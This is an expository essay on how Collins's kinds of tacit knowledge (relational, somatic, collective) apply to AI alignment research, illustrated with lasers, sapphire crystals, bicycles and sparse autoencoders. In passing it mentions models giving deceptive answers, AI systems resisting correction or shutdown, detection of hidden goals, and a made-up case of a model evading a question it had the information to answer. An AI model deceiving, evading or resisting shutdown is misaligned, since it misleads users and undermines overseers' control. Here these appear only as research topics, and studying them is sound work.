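# Relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge in AI alignment research

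## Tacit knowledge and alignment agendas: the background

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people have not passed on, or cannot pass on, through text, diagrams, code or other records alone. A suitable recipient can learn explicit knowledge from a record without meeting anyone who has it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi developed the idea of tacit knowledge from the 1940s onwards. The sociologist Harry Collins, who has studied since the early 1970s how scientists learn from one another, later split it into three kinds. AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what people mean them to pursue. Alignment researchers often publish code and trained models with their papers, so the written record can be unusually full, but it is still not enough to make a reader a competent judge of the work.

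Suppose a newcomer, a good programmer from another field, has downloaded an alignment paper, its code and the weights of the model it studies (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves). According to the paper, a certain pattern of activity appears inside the model when it gives a deceptive answer. The newcomer reruns the code and gets the same figures. Then a second group posts a similar result for a different model. To judge whether this second result is sound, the newcomer can check the arithmetic and whether the code matches the text. It is much harder for them to tell whether the comparison was fair, whether people in the field stopped trusting the test questions a year ago, or whether an effect of that size matters. Someone with three years in the area might form a view within minutes but have some trouble explaining it.

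Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe a similar real case from physics. In a 2014 study, Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor attacking the standard design of their detectors. One respondent called it "professionally done", with clear figures and mostly well-explained equations. The physicists all recognised it as fringe work and declined to follow it up. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the citations stayed within a small closed circle, the style seemed off, and the argument looked like a typical attack on relativity, a genre they considered outdated. Collins added another reason, which was that their training had taught them where to direct their attention in the first place.

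A newcomer could look up some of this, such as the author's record. Collins and Thorne say one could even imagine an index of self-citation, though they doubt that anyone would know where to set the threshold. The physicists were deciding what to ignore, which is easier than deciding whether a result is right, so the parallel with the alignment newcomer is not exact. But they still relied mostly on information that was not in the paper.

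### Knowing more than we can tell

Polanyi started from the claim that "we can know more than we can tell", a line from his book *The Tacit Dimension* that Thornton (2013) quotes in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*. His example is that we can recognise the face of a person we know among a million others, but usually cannot tell how we do it. His earlier paper *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) discusses the example in more detail. Most descriptions of a friend would fit millions of strangers. The British police of the time had a file of slides showing 550 facial characteristics, such as different sets of eyes, lips and chins. A witness could assemble a likeness from these, but the resulting picture was still only one clue among others. Even a photograph may not be enough. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over pictures of his suspected accomplice, a man named Gold, and recognised him only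 after seeing a film of him walking.

Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two ways of being aware of something. We attend to the face, and we rely on the features without attending to them. If we switch our attention to the features, we tend to lose sight of the face as a whole, much as a pianist who concentrates on his fingers can bring the performance to a halt. Polanyi thought trained scientific perception worked the same way. He noted in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966) that medical students struggle for weeks before they can make out the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. He also held that no rules account for how a scientist finds a good idea for starting an inquiry. He thought there were no firm rules for verifying or refuting the answer either, which is the newcomer's difficulty.

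Polanyi argued that passing on such a skill does not show that the teacher can put it into words, because the pupil has to discover by his own effort something the teacher could not tell him, and then cannot tell it in his turn. As evidence he cited an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock at the right syllables, but when questioned they could not identify those syllables. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the finding for some years and then confirmed it.

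The experiment supports the claim that people can learn to tell things apart by cues they cannot report, but judging a scientific result is a very different task. Polanyi connected the two by treating discovery as perception extended to harder material, and he acknowledged that this was his basic assumption.

Thornton points out that the slogan is also ambiguous. "Cannot tell" might mean that nobody can put all of the knowledge into words at one time, or that nobody ever could. People who want to train newcomers to a field faster need to know which meaning is right.

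### Three kinds under one label

Collins's first published paper, in 1974, was about scientists learning to build a new type of laser, the TEA laser, which none of them managed from written sources alone. He had not heard of Polanyi until a referee told him he was writing about tacit knowledge. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his later book, Collins concedes that all his earlier writing on the subject had conflated three different things.

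Collins was able to separate the three kinds of tacit knowledge by identifying the most mundane, relational knowledge. It stays unwritten only because someone is keeping it secret or hasn't realised that the other person needs telling. Much of what the laser builders lacked was of this sort. Until it is explained, the learner has to pick it up by spending time with someone who knows, just as with the deeper kinds. Polanyi's term "tacit knowledge" covered these cases along with bodily skills (somatic knowledge) and things that only members of a community can judge (collective knowledge), but a remedy for one kind will often do nothing for the others. A better appendix can supply a setting that a paper left out by oversight, but it can't give the reader a practised eye.

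Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, therefore divides tacit knowledge by what keeps it unwritten:

- Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but have not, because of secrecy, cost, wrong guesses about what others know, or not noticing that it matters.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge in a trained body or brain, which its holder cannot use as instructions but which science could explain or a machine reproduce.
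- Collective tacit knowledge is knowledge of how to judge and act correctly by a group's standards, which a person acquires by taking part in the group.

Henry's *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties* applies all three kinds of tacit knowledge to a patient's visit to the doctor about a rash. The doctor is running late and doesn't notice that the patient is annoyed at the wait. This knowledge is relational because she could have mentioned her annoyance and he could have paid more attention. The patient can't tell him exactly when the rash began or how it has changed, because nobody can feel small shifts in skin temperature or in the antibodies in their blood. This knowledge is somatic because a machine could measure both. The diagnostic chart depends on collective knowledge, since it is useful only to a doctor who can already tell a rash from a bruise or a burn, and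 only where people think a rash is worth a visit.

The somatic example is the least convincing of these. A patient who never sensed her antibody levels seems to lack the knowledge rather than hold it tacitly. Thornton similarly complains that, throughout his scheme, Collins ends up describing tasks and processes in the world when he should describe how people know them.

### Why no activity belongs to one kind

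Collins warns against assigning each profession a single kind of tacit knowledge. The kinds mostly occur together, and they look and feel the same to the person experiencing them, which is probably why nobody had separated them before. One of his reviewers, Charles Lowney, had offered the skill of a master craftsman as an example of relational tacit knowledge and had discussed the fighting arts as a case of the somatic kind. Collins answered that both cases also involve some collective knowledge.

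Riding a bicycle takes somatic knowledge to stay upright and collective knowledge to get through traffic. A martial artist likewise has trained reflexes, but the group decides which moves are right, and it would not accept hitting the opponent over the head with a baseball bat, even though that would win the fight. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, but how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable is a collective judgement.

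The labels "somatic" and "collective" therefore apply to pieces of knowledge within an activity, not to the activity as a whole. For example, an alignment researcher looking at a plot of a model's internal activity may use all three kinds of tacit knowledge within a few seconds, without noticing the shift from one to another. On Collins's definitions, knowing that the lab's plotting script drops extreme values without warning would be relational. Seeing at a glance that the curve has an odd shape would be largely somatic, if a trained brain counts as a body part for this purpose. Knowing whether the odd shape amounts to a finding would be collective, because that depends on what the field accepts.

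Researchers cannot tell which kind of knowledge they are using, so asking them will not settle much. Henry adds that Collins does not regard the boundaries between the kinds as always clear or fixed. Better evidence comes from watching what happens when somebody tries to write the knowledge down, or when the person who has it leaves.

### What an alignment agenda is

An alignment agenda is a research programme with a shared problem, methods and standard of success that aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Of these, the problem is the easiest for outsiders to identify. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) sorts the field's agendas by the problem they address. It lists 24 under the problem that human values are fragile and hard to specify, and 6 under the problem that an AI system pursuing a goal has reasons to resist correction or shutdown.

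Two groups can use the same tools and still belong to different agendas. The same survey's entry on *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes researchers who use lightweight ways of reading and steering a model's internal activity to solve concrete safety problems, such as detecting hidden goals, without aiming for a complete account of how the model works. They count a working detector as a success, while a researcher who wants the complete account might think the work has barely begun. A newcomer has to learn which standard a group applies, and is unlikely to find it in a paper's methods section.

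Four agendas serve as test cases here, chosen because they differ in how much they lean on experiments.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. They look for components or patterns of activity that seem to represent a particular fact or perform a particular step in a computation. They then alter these and check whether the behaviour changes as their explanation predicts.

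Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI work that people cannot easily check themselves. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) describes these as situations where direct evaluation is impossible or impractical. In one well-known proposal, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, in the hope that a judge weaker than the models can recognise a flaw once an opponent has pointed it out.

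Post-training follows a language model's initial training on text and shapes how the model behaves. In the most common version, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the main model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers use post-training to make models more capable as well as better behaved, so only part of it is alignment work.

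Agent foundations is theoretical research on what goals, beliefs and decisions are in an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. It mostly produces definitions, proofs and arguments about which definitions are worth having, and experiments seldom decide between them. It also fits poorly into Collins's scheme. A mathematician's sense that one route to a proof looks promising is individual intellectual tacit knowledge, meaning one person's trained but unstated judgement in thinking. Collins is interested in how groups take up ideas and, by his own account, not in how individuals come by them, so his scheme has no obvious place for that sense.

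### Three questions, and how far the evidence goes

Collins holds that relational and somatic tacit knowledge can both become explicit in principle. But he counts explaining a skill scientifically, or building a machine that has it, as making it explicit, and neither need produce instructions that a newcomer could follow.

Collins proposes that collective tacit knowledge is the kind that resists being written down, at least "as far as we can foresee". He allows that a scientific explanation of social life could change this.

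The remaining question is which kinds of tacit knowledge an agenda depends on. An agenda depends on a piece of knowledge if its work would fail, or require far more resources, if the people who hold that knowledge were gone and only the records were left. The knowledge an agenda depends on is not always the hardest to write down. A forgotten setting that takes one line to record can stop a replication for months, while the agenda may be able to do without some deep skill that is hard to put into words.

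Applying Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge to alignment is new, though the field does use the general idea. The *Tacit Knowledge* page on the Alignment Forum, where many alignment researchers publish, defines it as knowledge that verbal or written instruction cannot properly transmit. The page gives great art and the assessment of startups as examples and does not divide tacit knowledge further. Recent work on measuring unstated judgement includes *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), which concerns the preferences that AI systems learn from people.

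In a related experiment from the humanities, Deng and Liu (2026), in *The Relic Condition*, extracted the reasoning habits of two scholars from their publications alone and used them to steer a language model. Three senior academics judged the model's peer reviews and advice to doctoral students to be up to professional standard. Deng and Liu present this as a challenge to the common assumption that tacit knowledge protects such work from capture by machines. If they are right, publications can reveal much that their author never set out to state. However, the test covered only two scholars in one subfield, and because it measured the quality of the output, it could not show how much of the scholars' knowledge the extraction missed.

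None of this work sorts alignment researchers' skills into relational, somatic and collective. Any such classification in this report without a named source is an inference from Collins's definitions, often by analogy with physicists or doctors, and a study of alignment researchers at work could show it to be wrong.

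## What it means to write knowledge down

Collins sorts tacit knowledge by what keeps it unwritten, so he must first define what writing it down involves. He thinks the usual vocabulary is muddled. The dictionary defines "tacit" as unspoken, the opposite of "explicit". Polanyi uses the word for what we cannot tell, and the opposite of that is "explicable". A setting accidentally left out of a paper is tacit only in the dictionary's sense, since the author could easily add it.

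Computers have made it even harder to say what counts as explicit knowledge. When people were the only readers, a text was explicit if a person could use it. Now machines easily run programs that no human could carry out, and it isn't obvious whether those programs are explicit knowledge.

Collins avoids this problem by starting from physical records, which he calls strings. A string is any object with a pattern that someone could interpret, such as ink on paper, sound waves in the air or magnetic marks on a tape. It has no meaning of its own, and its effect depends on what or whom it reaches. Collins told his reviewers that he wanted a word "so general that it meant almost nothing", because terms like "symbol" already imply meaning.

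### Four senses of "explicit"

People say they have made something explicit when they have done any of four things, according to Collins:

- Elaboration means saying more. Two friends exchange a remark that a bystander cannot follow, notice the puzzled look, and explain at length.
- Transformation means changing the form of the record. Nobody can read a CD by looking at it, but a computer turns its contents into words on a screen.
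- Mechanisation means building a machine that does the task. A skilled worker guides a spray head around a metal chair while a machine records the movements on tape, and the machine then repeats them on the next chair.
- Scientific explanation means working out the causes. Ballistics, for example, accounts for the flight of a rugby ball.

A written description of a skill can be accurate without helping anyone perform it. Collins compares two newspaper passages about kicking a rugby ball between the posts. In one, the England full-back Jonathan Webb describes his routine: four precise steps back, a pause to picture the kick, then a sideways shuffle whose length depends on the make of ball. In the other, a writer describes the kicker's best position as a point on a hyperbola and the ball as an ellipsoid on a parabolic path. Another player might learn something from Webb's account. The geometry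 would be useful in a ballistics exam or to an engineer designing a kicking machine, but hardly to anyone about to take a kick.

Collins does not count every way of passing on knowledge as making it explicit. He excludes cases where the recipient changes but the record doesn't, as when a pupil practises until her muscles and brain have changed, or lives among a group until its standards become her own. He says this is just how we use the word. His list of four senses has no theory behind it, so it is best used as a checklist. He admits that he put it together "with a lot of sweat" and would be happier if something explained why there are four senses and not three or five.

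Much written advice is hard to classify as either tacit or explicit knowledge. Learner cyclists do better if they look well ahead rather than at the ground, and it helps them to know that balancing takes between half an hour and half a day to learn. Some golfers hum the "Blue Danube" to time their swing. People can write such tips down and pass them on, but they only help someone who is going to learn by practice anyway. Collins accepts calling them explicit knowledge in everyday speech, as long as nobody concludes that the skill itself has been written down. The documents that research groups give to new members probably contain a lot of advice like this.

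### The bicycle

Balancing on a bicycle is the standard example of a skill that science can explain and riders cannot. In the paper that includes the X-ray example, Polanyi gives the rule himself. A rider who is tipping to one side has to steer into a curve on that side, with a radius proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of lean. With the constants filled in, the rule is

r = v² / (g tan α)

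where r is the radius of the curve, v is the speed, α is the lean from the vertical and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 m/s². (For small angles, tan α is almost the same as α in radians, which gives Polanyi's version.) The formula comes from balancing two effects. Gravity pulls the leaning bicycle further over, in proportion to g sin α. The sideways grip of the tyres, which bends the bicycle's path into a curve, tips it back up in proportion to (v²/r) cos α. Setting these equal and solving for r gives the rule.

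At 5 m/s, a gentle cycling speed, a lean of 5 degrees needs a curve with a radius of about 29 m, and a lean of 10 degrees needs one of about 14 m. Doubling the speed quadruples each radius. To use the rule, a rider would have to measure the lean and the speed, do the division and set the handlebars, all before the lean had changed. Even then, a curve of the right radius only stops the lean from increasing. To come upright, the rider has to turn more tightly, then straighten out, and repeat this at the next wobble. Polanyi concludes that such knowledge is "ineffectual, unless known tacitly".

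Collins argues that speed is the only obstacle to riding a bicycle from written instructions. If our brains worked a million times faster, or if we cycled on a small asteroid with almost no gravity, a bicycle would seem to topple very slowly. A rider could then look up the right steering angle in a booklet and turn the handlebars to match, like someone assembling flat-pack furniture.

Engineers have built machines that do the balancing calculations riders cannot do in their heads. *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle*, a 2026 paper about a bicycle robot that drives and jumps, traces the field back to early work on the equations of a bicycle's motion. That work led to robots that balance by steering, including Ghostrider, which drove itself at high speed. Balancing by steering alone is difficult at low speed, as human learners are also warned, so designers have often added spinning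 wheels, gyroscopes or pendulums.

Some newer robots balance without anyone having written out a rule for steering. *CycleRL* (2026) trained a bicycle controller in simulation using reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error according to a score, here for balance, speed and steering, and then transferred it to a real bicycle. The paper presents this as a way to rely less on accurate equations of motion. In *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot trained with similar methods does wheelies and front flips, gets over tables up to a metre high, and makes more than 15 jumps in a row. Engineers can build a machine with this skill without being able to state how its controller determines when to turn the handlebars.

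Balancing is therefore explicable by mechanisation and scientific explanation but, at least for people in ordinary gravity, not by elaboration or transformation. Neither lengthening the manual nor turning it into a diagram will keep a learner upright.

### What "cannot" means

Polanyi's slogan depends on the word "can", and people mean very different things by "cannot". Collins distinguishes eight grades of "cannot", from the most absolute to the most trivial.

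| Grade of "cannot" | What stands in the way | Collins's example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical impossibility | A contradiction | Having our cake and eating it |
| Scientific principle | A law of nature | Travelling faster than light |
| Logistic principle | A known method would take more than the universe contains | Listing and storing every possible chess game |
| Logistic practice | A known method would take more resources than anyone could gather | A rocket that carries a person at 280,000 km per second |
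| Technological impossibility | Nobody knows a method, and finding one would take a new principle | A car battery with the energy density of a tank of fuel |
| Technical competence | Known principles should be enough, but nobody has managed it yet | Translating the Rosetta Stone, before scholars succeeded |
| Somatic limit | The human body | Running a mile in under two minutes |
| Contingency | Circumstances between particular people | Keeping a secret, or not knowing what the other person needs to know |

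The forgotten setting belongs at the bottom of the table, and the cyclist who can't use Polanyi's formula faces a somatic limit. Collins claims that collective knowledge is inexplicable "as far as we can foresee", which seems to fit technological impossibility. In his reply to reviewers, he says the phrase means that we will not get there "by incremental steps from what we know now".

A new invention could overturn the claim, or a later discovery could confirm it. Before the telephone, most people would have said that nobody could hold a conversation with someone more than a mile away, which was true of the methods they knew. In the eighteenth century, somebody might have said that there was no foreseeable way to build a perpetual motion machine, without knowing that the conservation of energy would later rule it out for good. Collins does not say which case collective knowledge will resemble.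 He expected some critics to answer that only technical competence was missing, and he thought the future direction of AI research depended on who was right.

This makes the claim more modest than it sounds, and also harder to refute. What people can foresee changes, so a claim that was reasonable in 2010 can become false later without having been a mistake at the time.

### Is this answer evasive?

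An invented case from post-training shows how the four senses might apply to a judgement in alignment work. The classification is an inference from Collins's definitions.

A user asks whether an investment fund charges a fee for early withdrawal. The model replies that fees vary from fund to fund and advises reading the terms carefully. If the user has pasted the terms into the conversation, an experienced rater will probably call this evasive at once. If the model has never had the terms, the same reply might be fair, although admitting that it doesn't know would be better. The developer wants new raters, or a machine, to make the same judgment.

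The obvious first step is to add detail. The team begins with a one-line guideline to mark an answer as evasive if it doesn't address the question. Raters disagree about the fund, so the team adds that the model must have had the information and left it out without saying so. Then somebody asks about a fee that appears only in a footnote on page 40, and the team has to decide whether the model "had" that information. Collins, following Wittgenstein, argues that rules do not contain the rules for their own application. His example is the advice not to walk too close to other people in the street, which doesn't help someone who doesn't know what "too close" means there.

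In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, Thornton argues that Collins has drawn the wrong lesson from Wittgenstein. Just because someone could doubt how to apply a rule does not mean that anyone does. Wittgenstein also held that an explanation need not leave the pupil to guess the essential thing, because the teacher can give the pupil every explanation the teacher could give himself. On this view, a rating guideline is finished once raters who share a language and training stop disagreeing. That seems right as a practical standard, but it makes the guideline complete only for those raters.

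The team could also collect 2,000 old answers with a verdict on each. This comes closest to transformation, but only loosely, because the collection records past decisions and is not the guideline in another form. The scheme also leaves unclear whether such a collection makes the raters' knowledge explicit. Collins counts anything a go-between can carry as explicit knowledge, and a courier could deliver the collection. But a newcomer who practises on the 2,000 cases has been trained, in a sense, and Collins does not count training as making knowledge explicit. She may end up judging well and still be unable to say how. For a developer whose experienced raters have all left, the useful test is whether newcomers who have only the collection learn to judge as the old raters did.

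Mechanisation would be a classifier, a model that the team trains on those verdicts to estimate how likely an answer is to be evasive.

A scientific explanation of evasion would be a theory of why models evade. Suppose researchers found that a model becomes vague when its training has punished wrong answers more heavily than unhelpful ones, and could predict which questions would make it vague. A rater could memorise this theory and be no quicker at spotting an evasive answer. The theory would also be about models, so explaining how raters recognise evasion would require a different one.

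### A classifier that nobody can read

Suppose the classifier agrees with the experienced raters on almost every new answer, but nobody can work out how. On Collins's account, the team has still made the judgement explicit by mechanisation. He points out that a trained neural network on an ordinary computer consists of 0s and 1s, which anyone can copy to a second computer that will then behave identically. Nobody can do that with a human brain. In his view, neural network enthusiasts should have celebrated something tacit becoming explicit, not a machine acquiring tacit knowledge. He also thought that such a network could do only the equivalent of what Pavlov's dog did. That comparison is outdated, but his point about copying still holds.

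Collins conflates two senses of "accessible". He calls a string accessible when someone can describe its elements and what each one does, as a programmer can say what would happen if a particular 0 became a 1. A network's weights are accessible in the sense that anyone with the file can copy them. But the team can have the file without knowing which weights matter for the answer about the fund, or why.

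In his reply to reviewers, Collins adds a condition he had left out of the book. Building a machine makes something explicit because no one would build it "unless they could use/interpret it". The team can use the classifier, for instance to sort a million answers overnight, but interpreting its scores requires more of them. Collins gives his height as 69 inches, which a pocket calculator converts to 175.26 cm. That figure is absurdly precise, since his height changes by more than the last digit with every breath. People round it off and hardly notice that they are correcting the machine. Somebody similarly has to decide what to do about an answer that scores 0.6, and to notice if the classifier starts flagging honest uncertainty.

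The chair-spraying machine has a related weakness because its tape works only for chairs like the one the worker sprayed. The worker also knew which surfaces matter most, what a good finish looks like and that paint costs money, but the tape records none of this. If the developer changes its policy on financial questions, raters can change their verdicts after one meeting, but the classifier will keep applying the old standard until someone retrains it on new labels.

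So the team has mechanised the judgement for answers like those in the training data, and for people who already know what to do with a score. A new rater can't learn the judgement by reading the weights. She could feed the classifier hundreds of answers and practise against its scores, but then she would be using it as another collection of labelled examples. The team might also use the classifier to see how much its guideline leaves out. If the classifier predicts raters' verdicts better than a model limited to the written criteria, the difference is the articulability gap.

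### Explicit for whom, and when

Polanyi's formula describes the motion of a bicycle, and the theory of evasion describes the behaviour of models. Neither describes what the skilled person knows, and this is the basis of Thornton's main objection. In a magazine article that Thornton quotes, Collins notes that a robot with fast enough reactions might ride by Polanyi's formula, and concludes that this part of riding is "not quite so tacit after all". Thornton finds it strange that a robot somewhere else could make a human rider's knowledge less tacit when she has learned nothing and rides exactly as before. He calls this "action at a distance" and argues that Collins has confused a person's knowledge with the process the person knows how to carry out.

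Thornton makes the same point with typing. A skilled typist finds the keys without thinking, a beginner hunts for each letter, and a machine scans a page and types it out. One might say that the typist has tacit knowledge of where the keys are, the beginner has explicit knowledge, and the machine has none. Collins passes over these differences because he is interested in the task all three perform. Thornton blames this on Collins's decision to start from strings. If almost any patterned object is a string, then almost any chain of cause and effect can count as making something explicit, and it's hard to see what would remain tacit.

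Replying to other critics, Collins says that someone who can ride a bicycle knows how to ride one, whether or not they know how they do it. He wants to treat knowledge as "stuff" that people pass around, but he also holds that only humans know anything, and he admits that he has not quite reconciled the two.

Thornton is right about the rider. Likewise, a rater's knowledge doesn't become any less tacit when a developer builds a classifier. The developer may need that rater less, but finding out requires looking at the task, as Collins does. Calling knowledge "less tacit" confuses whether the rater's knowledge has changed with whether the developer still needs the rater as much.

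Soler and Zwart (2013), in *Collins's taxonomy of tacit knowledge*, propose that anyone who calls knowledge tacit, explicit or explicable should say for whom and when, and that anyone using "explicit" or "explicable" should also say which of the four senses they mean. This would prevent much of this confusion, including some in Collins's own book. At one point he describes scientists' research into bodily skills as "the third meaning of explicable", which in his table is mechanisation, but he appears to mean explanation.

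Under this rule, the claim "our standard for evasive answers is explicit" is not yet usable. Somebody could check the claim that "since the March revision, raters with a month's experience can apply the standard to questions about money from the guideline alone." This version also allows for knowledge to be tacit at one time and explicit at another, which Collins does not find puzzling.

From here on, "written down" means "explicit" as defined at the outset, that is, learnable from a record alone. This includes elaboration and transformation, as well as labelled examples when people can learn from them alone. Knowledge is "mechanised" if a machine does the task, and "explained" if science can account for the skill. Neither implies that a newcomer could learn it from a record. Unless stated otherwise, "tacit" means tacit for a technically able newcomer who has the field's current papers, code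 and model weights but has not yet worked with the people who produced them.

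## Relational tacit knowledge: what could be told but is not

Collins says that relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Lacking it can still delay a laboratory by half a year, and his studies of a laser and of a sapphire crystal contain many examples.

### Copying a laser

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got above about half an atmosphere, because the laser needs an even electrical discharge, and a discharge through dense gas tends to collapse into an arc. The Canadians used pulses too short for an arc to build up and sent them across the laser's axis, so the design was named TEA, for "transversely excited atmospheric". The device was small and cheap, and anyone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days.

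In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the laser's design reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and he later interviewed the North American laboratories they had learned from. Several people had tried to build it from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, and all had failed. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Go-betweens did not help, and twice people told Collins they had failed to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

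Some of the gaps in the literature were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other gaps were accidental. The laboratory that designed one version of the laser passed on the equations for its curved electrodes, but also gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One British group found them impossible to make. Another had filed theirs roughly to shape from templates, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of these lasers worked. Collins estimated that talking to each other could have saved the groups about six months and £2,000.

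In 1974 Collins took the episode as evidence of rules that might be impossible to formulate even in principle. The banister rail supports his later view that much of the knowledge involved was relational, since someone could easily have written "the tolerances are loose". He acknowledged that he picked a new field because such learning is easier to see there, and he did not claim that nobody could ever build the laser from print. A later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that set out to follow it still began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances, and changed the electrode material after the call.

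### The sapphire crystal

The second case concerns a measurement. For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals could reach a quality factor, or Q, of 400 million at room temperature. Q measures how slowly a vibrating object loses energy:

Q = π f τ

where f is the frequency of vibration and τ is the time the vibration takes to shrink to about 37% of its starting size. At 40,000 vibrations a second, a typical figure for these crystals, a Q of 400 million makes τ about 53 minutes. Nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million, which makes it less than 7 minutes. Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors cared about the difference because mirrors with a higher Q add less noise. Some of them doubted the Russian figure.

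The experimenters hang a small crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it ringing and time how quickly the ringing fades. Mistakes nearly always lower the result, because the thread, the clamp that holds it and any leftover air can all drain energy. A low reading may therefore be due to the experimenter's technique rather than the quality of the crystal.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) follows a group at Glasgow University that was trying to match the result. In the summer of 1998 its members spent a week in Moscow, then a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the group tried 20 ways of hanging it over three weeks without measuring a Q above about 20 million. When they told him, he checked his notebooks and replied that this crystal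 wasn't as good as he had said. They went on trusting him because they had watched him work. He came back in June 1999 with another crystal, and after a week the group measured a Q of more than 100 million. A member of the group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

The Glasgow team had learned several small things from Checkhov. They had been pumping air out of the chamber for two and a half hours before every run, while he pumped for half as long and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement. He used a much shorter thread, so that its own vibrations were less likely to match the crystal's, and he used fine Chinese silk where they had used steel piano wire. He greased the thread with lard or by running it across the bridge of his nose. Some people's skin was too dry for this, and the Glasgow notebooks came to include entries such as "Fred-greased Russian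 thread". Above all, he made tiny adjustments for days before he believed a reading.

Some of this was already in print. Braginsky's book on the subject recommends a film of fat, such as pork fat, where the thread touches the crystal. It also shows a very short thread in a diagram, but Collins remarks that a reader could easily assume the diagram is schematic.

This is weaker evidence for personal contact than the laser study. The first crystal was a poor one, so failing with it is little evidence about the group's skill, and in July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported matching the Russian results independently. Collins's practical suggestion, that papers should state how hard a result was to get, holds either way. In his made-up example, the first success takes 17 months and about 165 runs, and each new sample now takes around seven two-hour runs, so a reader would know not to give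 up after a week.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

Alignment research has a well-documented counterpart to the laser in the sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits another network's activity into features. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as Arabic script. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability train sparse autoencoders because a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things.

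Suppose the model's activity at some layer is a list of n numbers, x. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, turns x into a much longer list of feature activations, f:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original list from the features, as x̂ = W_d f + b_d. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to make this quantity small:

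‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises bad reconstructions and the second penalises using many features at once, with λ setting the balance.

A feature is "dead" if the encoder gives it a negative value for every input. ReLU then outputs zero, even if the feature's weights change slightly, so training does not push those weights in any direction. The feature will probably stay dead, wasting memory and computing time.

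Any tricks people first used against dead features have left little trace. The earliest well-known recipe, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2023), gives specific numbers. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, they looked for features that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. They restarted each one so that it pointed towards an input the autoencoder was reconstructing badly, and set its encoder weights to 0.2 times the average size for living features. The factor has to be small so that the revived feature doesn't disturb the others, but the paper does not derive 0.2.

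Anthropic's interpretability team then revised the recipe in its monthly updates. In January 2024 it proposed "ghost grads", an artificial training signal for dead features. By April it had dropped both ghost grads and the restarts. It used different starting weights and a penalty that grew gradually over the first part of training, and fewer than 1% of features died.

The problem returned in larger autoencoders. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported that about 2% of features were dead in an autoencoder with 1 million features, 35% in one with 4 million and 65% in one with 34 million. A month later, in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that up to 90% could die without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in an autoencoder with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4's activity. They initialized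 the encoder as the transpose of the decoder (the same table of weights with rows and columns swapped) and added a second, lightly weighted objective that trained dead features to reconstruct what the live ones had missed.

By 2025 open-source training libraries included such fixes, and some researchers were losing interest in sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in March 2025 that it was giving them lower priority, after simpler methods had done better at detecting harmful requests. The company still released Gemma Scope 2, a large collection of ready-trained autoencoders and related tools, in December 2025. A newcomer in 2026 can therefore often download an autoencoder instead of training one. In the sapphire paper, Collins describes this as one way that difficult procedures become routine. Somebody packages the procedure in a "turnkey" form, and its users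 no longer need the tacit knowledge.

### Five reasons for not telling

Collins divides relational tacit knowledge into five sub-kinds, according to why nobody has told it, and admits that the category is a ragbag. His earlier list in the sapphire paper also had five, but it included abilities like speaking one's native language, which he later moved out of the relational kind. Matching the sub-kinds to sparse autoencoders is an inference from his definitions.

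*Concealed knowledge* is what people withhold on purpose. The laser scientists rarely refused a visit, but some answered questions without volunteering anything, so visitors missed whatever they didn't know to ask about. One scientist said he had always told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Collins also mentions Japanese potters, whose apprentices are expected to "steal" the master's secrets by watching.

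Anthropic and OpenAI published their methods for training sparse autoencoders but withheld some of the autoencoders they trained. Anthropic did not release Claude 3 Sonnet or the autoencoders it trained on that model. OpenAI released its code and its autoencoders for GPT-2, a small, old model, but not its large autoencoder for GPT-4. Outsiders could use the methods but could not check how they worked at full scale. Companies withhold much more about post-training.

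*Ostensive knowledge* is easier to show than to describe. For example, properly greased thread leaves a thin band on the sapphire. A Glasgow physicist could judge from the band that there was not quite enough grease, but he could not describe the right amount in words.

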